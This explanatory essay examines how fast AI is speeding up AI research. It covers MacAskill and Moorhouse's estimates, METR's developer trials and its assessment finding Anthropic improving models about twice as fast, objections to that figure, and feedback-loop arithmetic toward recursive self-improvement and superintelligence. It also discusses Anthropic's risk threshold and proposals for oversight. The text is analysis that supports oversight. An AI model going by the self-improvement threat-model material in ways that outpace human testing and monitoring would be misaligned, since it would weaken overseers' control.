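*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates how quickly the supply of AI research labour is growing. They start from three trends:

- Developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power each year in their largest training runs.
- Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year.
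- Improvements after the main stage of training, such as better prompting and access to tools, add the equivalent of another threefold gain.

Together these trends increase the effective computing power behind the best models more than thirtyfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse also count the growing number of chips available to run the models, and conclude that AI's total mental work is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year.

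If AI now did a thousandth as much research as people, and its work grew 26-fold a year while theirs grew by 5 per cent, AI would do about 60 per cent as much as people after two years and about fifteen times as much after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such growth to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They think mathematics and computer science would speed up more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments.

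Their forecast allows for steeply diminishing returns to research effort. Even if each doubling of effort increased the pace of progress by only 26 per cent, a thousandfold rise in effort would increase it tenfold. The forecast also does not require AI to speed up its own improvement, because present trends already account for most of the growth in research effort. But these trends depend on continued investment. If investors stopped funding ever larger training runs before AI could replace human researchers, the growth in AI labour might slow before it had much effect.

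The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for a strong feedback loop by comparing AI research with mathematics. As Noahpinion reports, he points out that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but recently solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He thinks AI became good at mathematics because developers could check its answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. People can also check the results of AI research, so he expects AI to improve at it just as suddenly.

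Patel adds that AI systems already work about ten times as fast as people and could work around the clock. He estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one.

Patel's comparison is strongest for small problems with quick tests, such as making a piece of training code run faster. Checking a proof takes little time or computing power, but finding out whether a new method works in a large model may take weeks and thousands of chips. If researchers had 50 times as many ideas and the same number of chips, each idea would get a fiftieth of the computing power. The researchers would need to become much better at choosing which ideas to test, and Patel's figures on speed do not show that they would.

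### How much AI helps people at work

METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has tried to measure how much AI helps software developers. In an early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) reported that in a later round, returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 per cent less.

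The margins of error for both later results included a slight slowdown. METR also warned that the trial had become unreliable because some developers and tasks had dropped out, and AI might have helped them much more than those that remained. The trial is therefore better evidence that AI tools improved during 2025 than of how much they helped by the end of the year.

People report much larger gains. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the trial found that it slowed developers down. The survey respondents were not the developers in the trial, but the contrast is a reason to distrust self-reports.

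Counting code avoids that problem, but more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more research. In July 2026, METR asked what an eightfold increase in code would imply about the output of Anthropic's researchers. In one standard economic model, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code multiplies total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Output also more than doubled in the other models METR tried.

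This calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of it were unnecessary, the real increase in code would be fourfold, and total output would only double. Even a correct figure for researchers would be higher than the figure for AI progress as a whole, which also depends on chips and data.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on AI progress as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

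The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all the evidence together, METR thinks the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

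Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the private data it used. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) They include:

- test scores for unreleased models
- the computing power that Anthropic used for different kinds of training
- past gains from better algorithms and more efficient use of chips and data
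- numbers of staff and the amount of code they produced
- spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI did by itself

METR also interviewed about fifteen staff. It gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

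### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

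The 80 per cent figure refers to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI accounts for about 40 per cent of current progress.

People still lead most of the research. According to Anthropic, the share of its research and development work that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. People supervised this work, however, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting people. One researcher said the team had found very promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked.

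Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, the overall gain could be much smaller. If people did half their work 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed, they would finish all of it only 1.8 times as fast.

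### Objections to METR's estimate

Ord objects that the test scores may exaggerate the change. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

This is a serious objection to the public measurement. METR's finding about training compute does not fully resolve it, because computing power can grow steadily on average while the largest training runs come at irregular intervals. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR agrees that evidence it cannot publish made it take the twofold estimate more seriously, but outsiders have to trust its judgement on this.

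The choice of data matters too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, though Rodriguez says almost every version gave around two. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because its models depend less on training that specifically improves test scores. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected a check against public data to cast doubt on METR's result, but the check convinced him of it.

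Well-specified tasks are also easier to grade and may be easier to improve on than a researcher's other work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that its index could exaggerate the real gain for this reason, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the tests can also miss progress. AI's scores in mathematics have not risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

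AI progress has sped up before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. A new way of training models can therefore speed up progress, and METR's case for AI as the main cause depends heavily on the private evidence it used to weigh other explanations.

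### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had previously reported a smaller effect. Its August 2026 public risk report said AI had sped up the company's progress by less than a factor of two. In September, its technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a factor of at least 1.5, and a similar document for Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz.

These figures and METR's are mostly compatible. METR explains that its estimate is higher than the one for Haiku because it included newer, unreleased models. The Haiku figure falls within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The August report assessed models as they stood on 15 July, whereas METR's estimate is for October, after Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

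The disagreement is about how Anthropic described its data in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the risk report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

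The difference matters because Anthropic had set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. It had planned to have much stronger security and monitoring by then. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

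An acceleration of 1.97 is too close to 2 for anyone to be sure whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. The answer also depends on whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only the part that AI causes. If the overall pace has exactly doubled and AI causes 80 per cent of the increase, AI's part alone would raise the pace to 1.8 times the old one. In November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had now crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic considered both its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

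### From a doubled pace to an explosion

If AI doubles the pace of progress once and the pace then holds steady, ten years' worth of progress takes five years, which is far from an explosion. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

METR's figures give a rough estimate of *k*. If AI causes 40 per cent of current progress and the pace has settled, each improvement leads to an average of 0.4 further ones. The reactor formula gives the same result, since dividing the pace of 1.2 from other sources by 1 − 0.4 gives the total pace of 2. By this estimate, Anthropic is still well below the point at which AI could sustain its own improvement. The true *k* may be higher, because recent models have not yet had time to contribute much to their successors.

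The pace also rises more steeply as *k* approaches one. If other sources continued to contribute 1.2, a *k* of 0.8 would make progress six times as fast as before October 2025, and a *k* of 0.9 would make it twelve times as fast. If *k* were one or more, the improvements would sustain themselves until they became harder to find or chips or data ran short.

METR found no sign of a serious shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms that would stop progress within the next twelve months, so it sees a significant risk of faster acceleration. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in this conclusion. McCandlish also notes METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

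Some researchers have changed their forecasts substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller acceleration this year, said the report made superintelligence within one or two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Both forecasts require the feedback loop to become much stronger than METR measured.

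Ord shows that no finite record of returns can prove whether growth will eventually explode, because the returns may change later, though more years of test scores would still help. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, meaning how long each round of AI development takes. If capability rose quickly while each round still took six months, that would point to larger gains per round. If the rounds shrank from six months to three and then to six weeks, people would have less time to test each model before it began work on the next.
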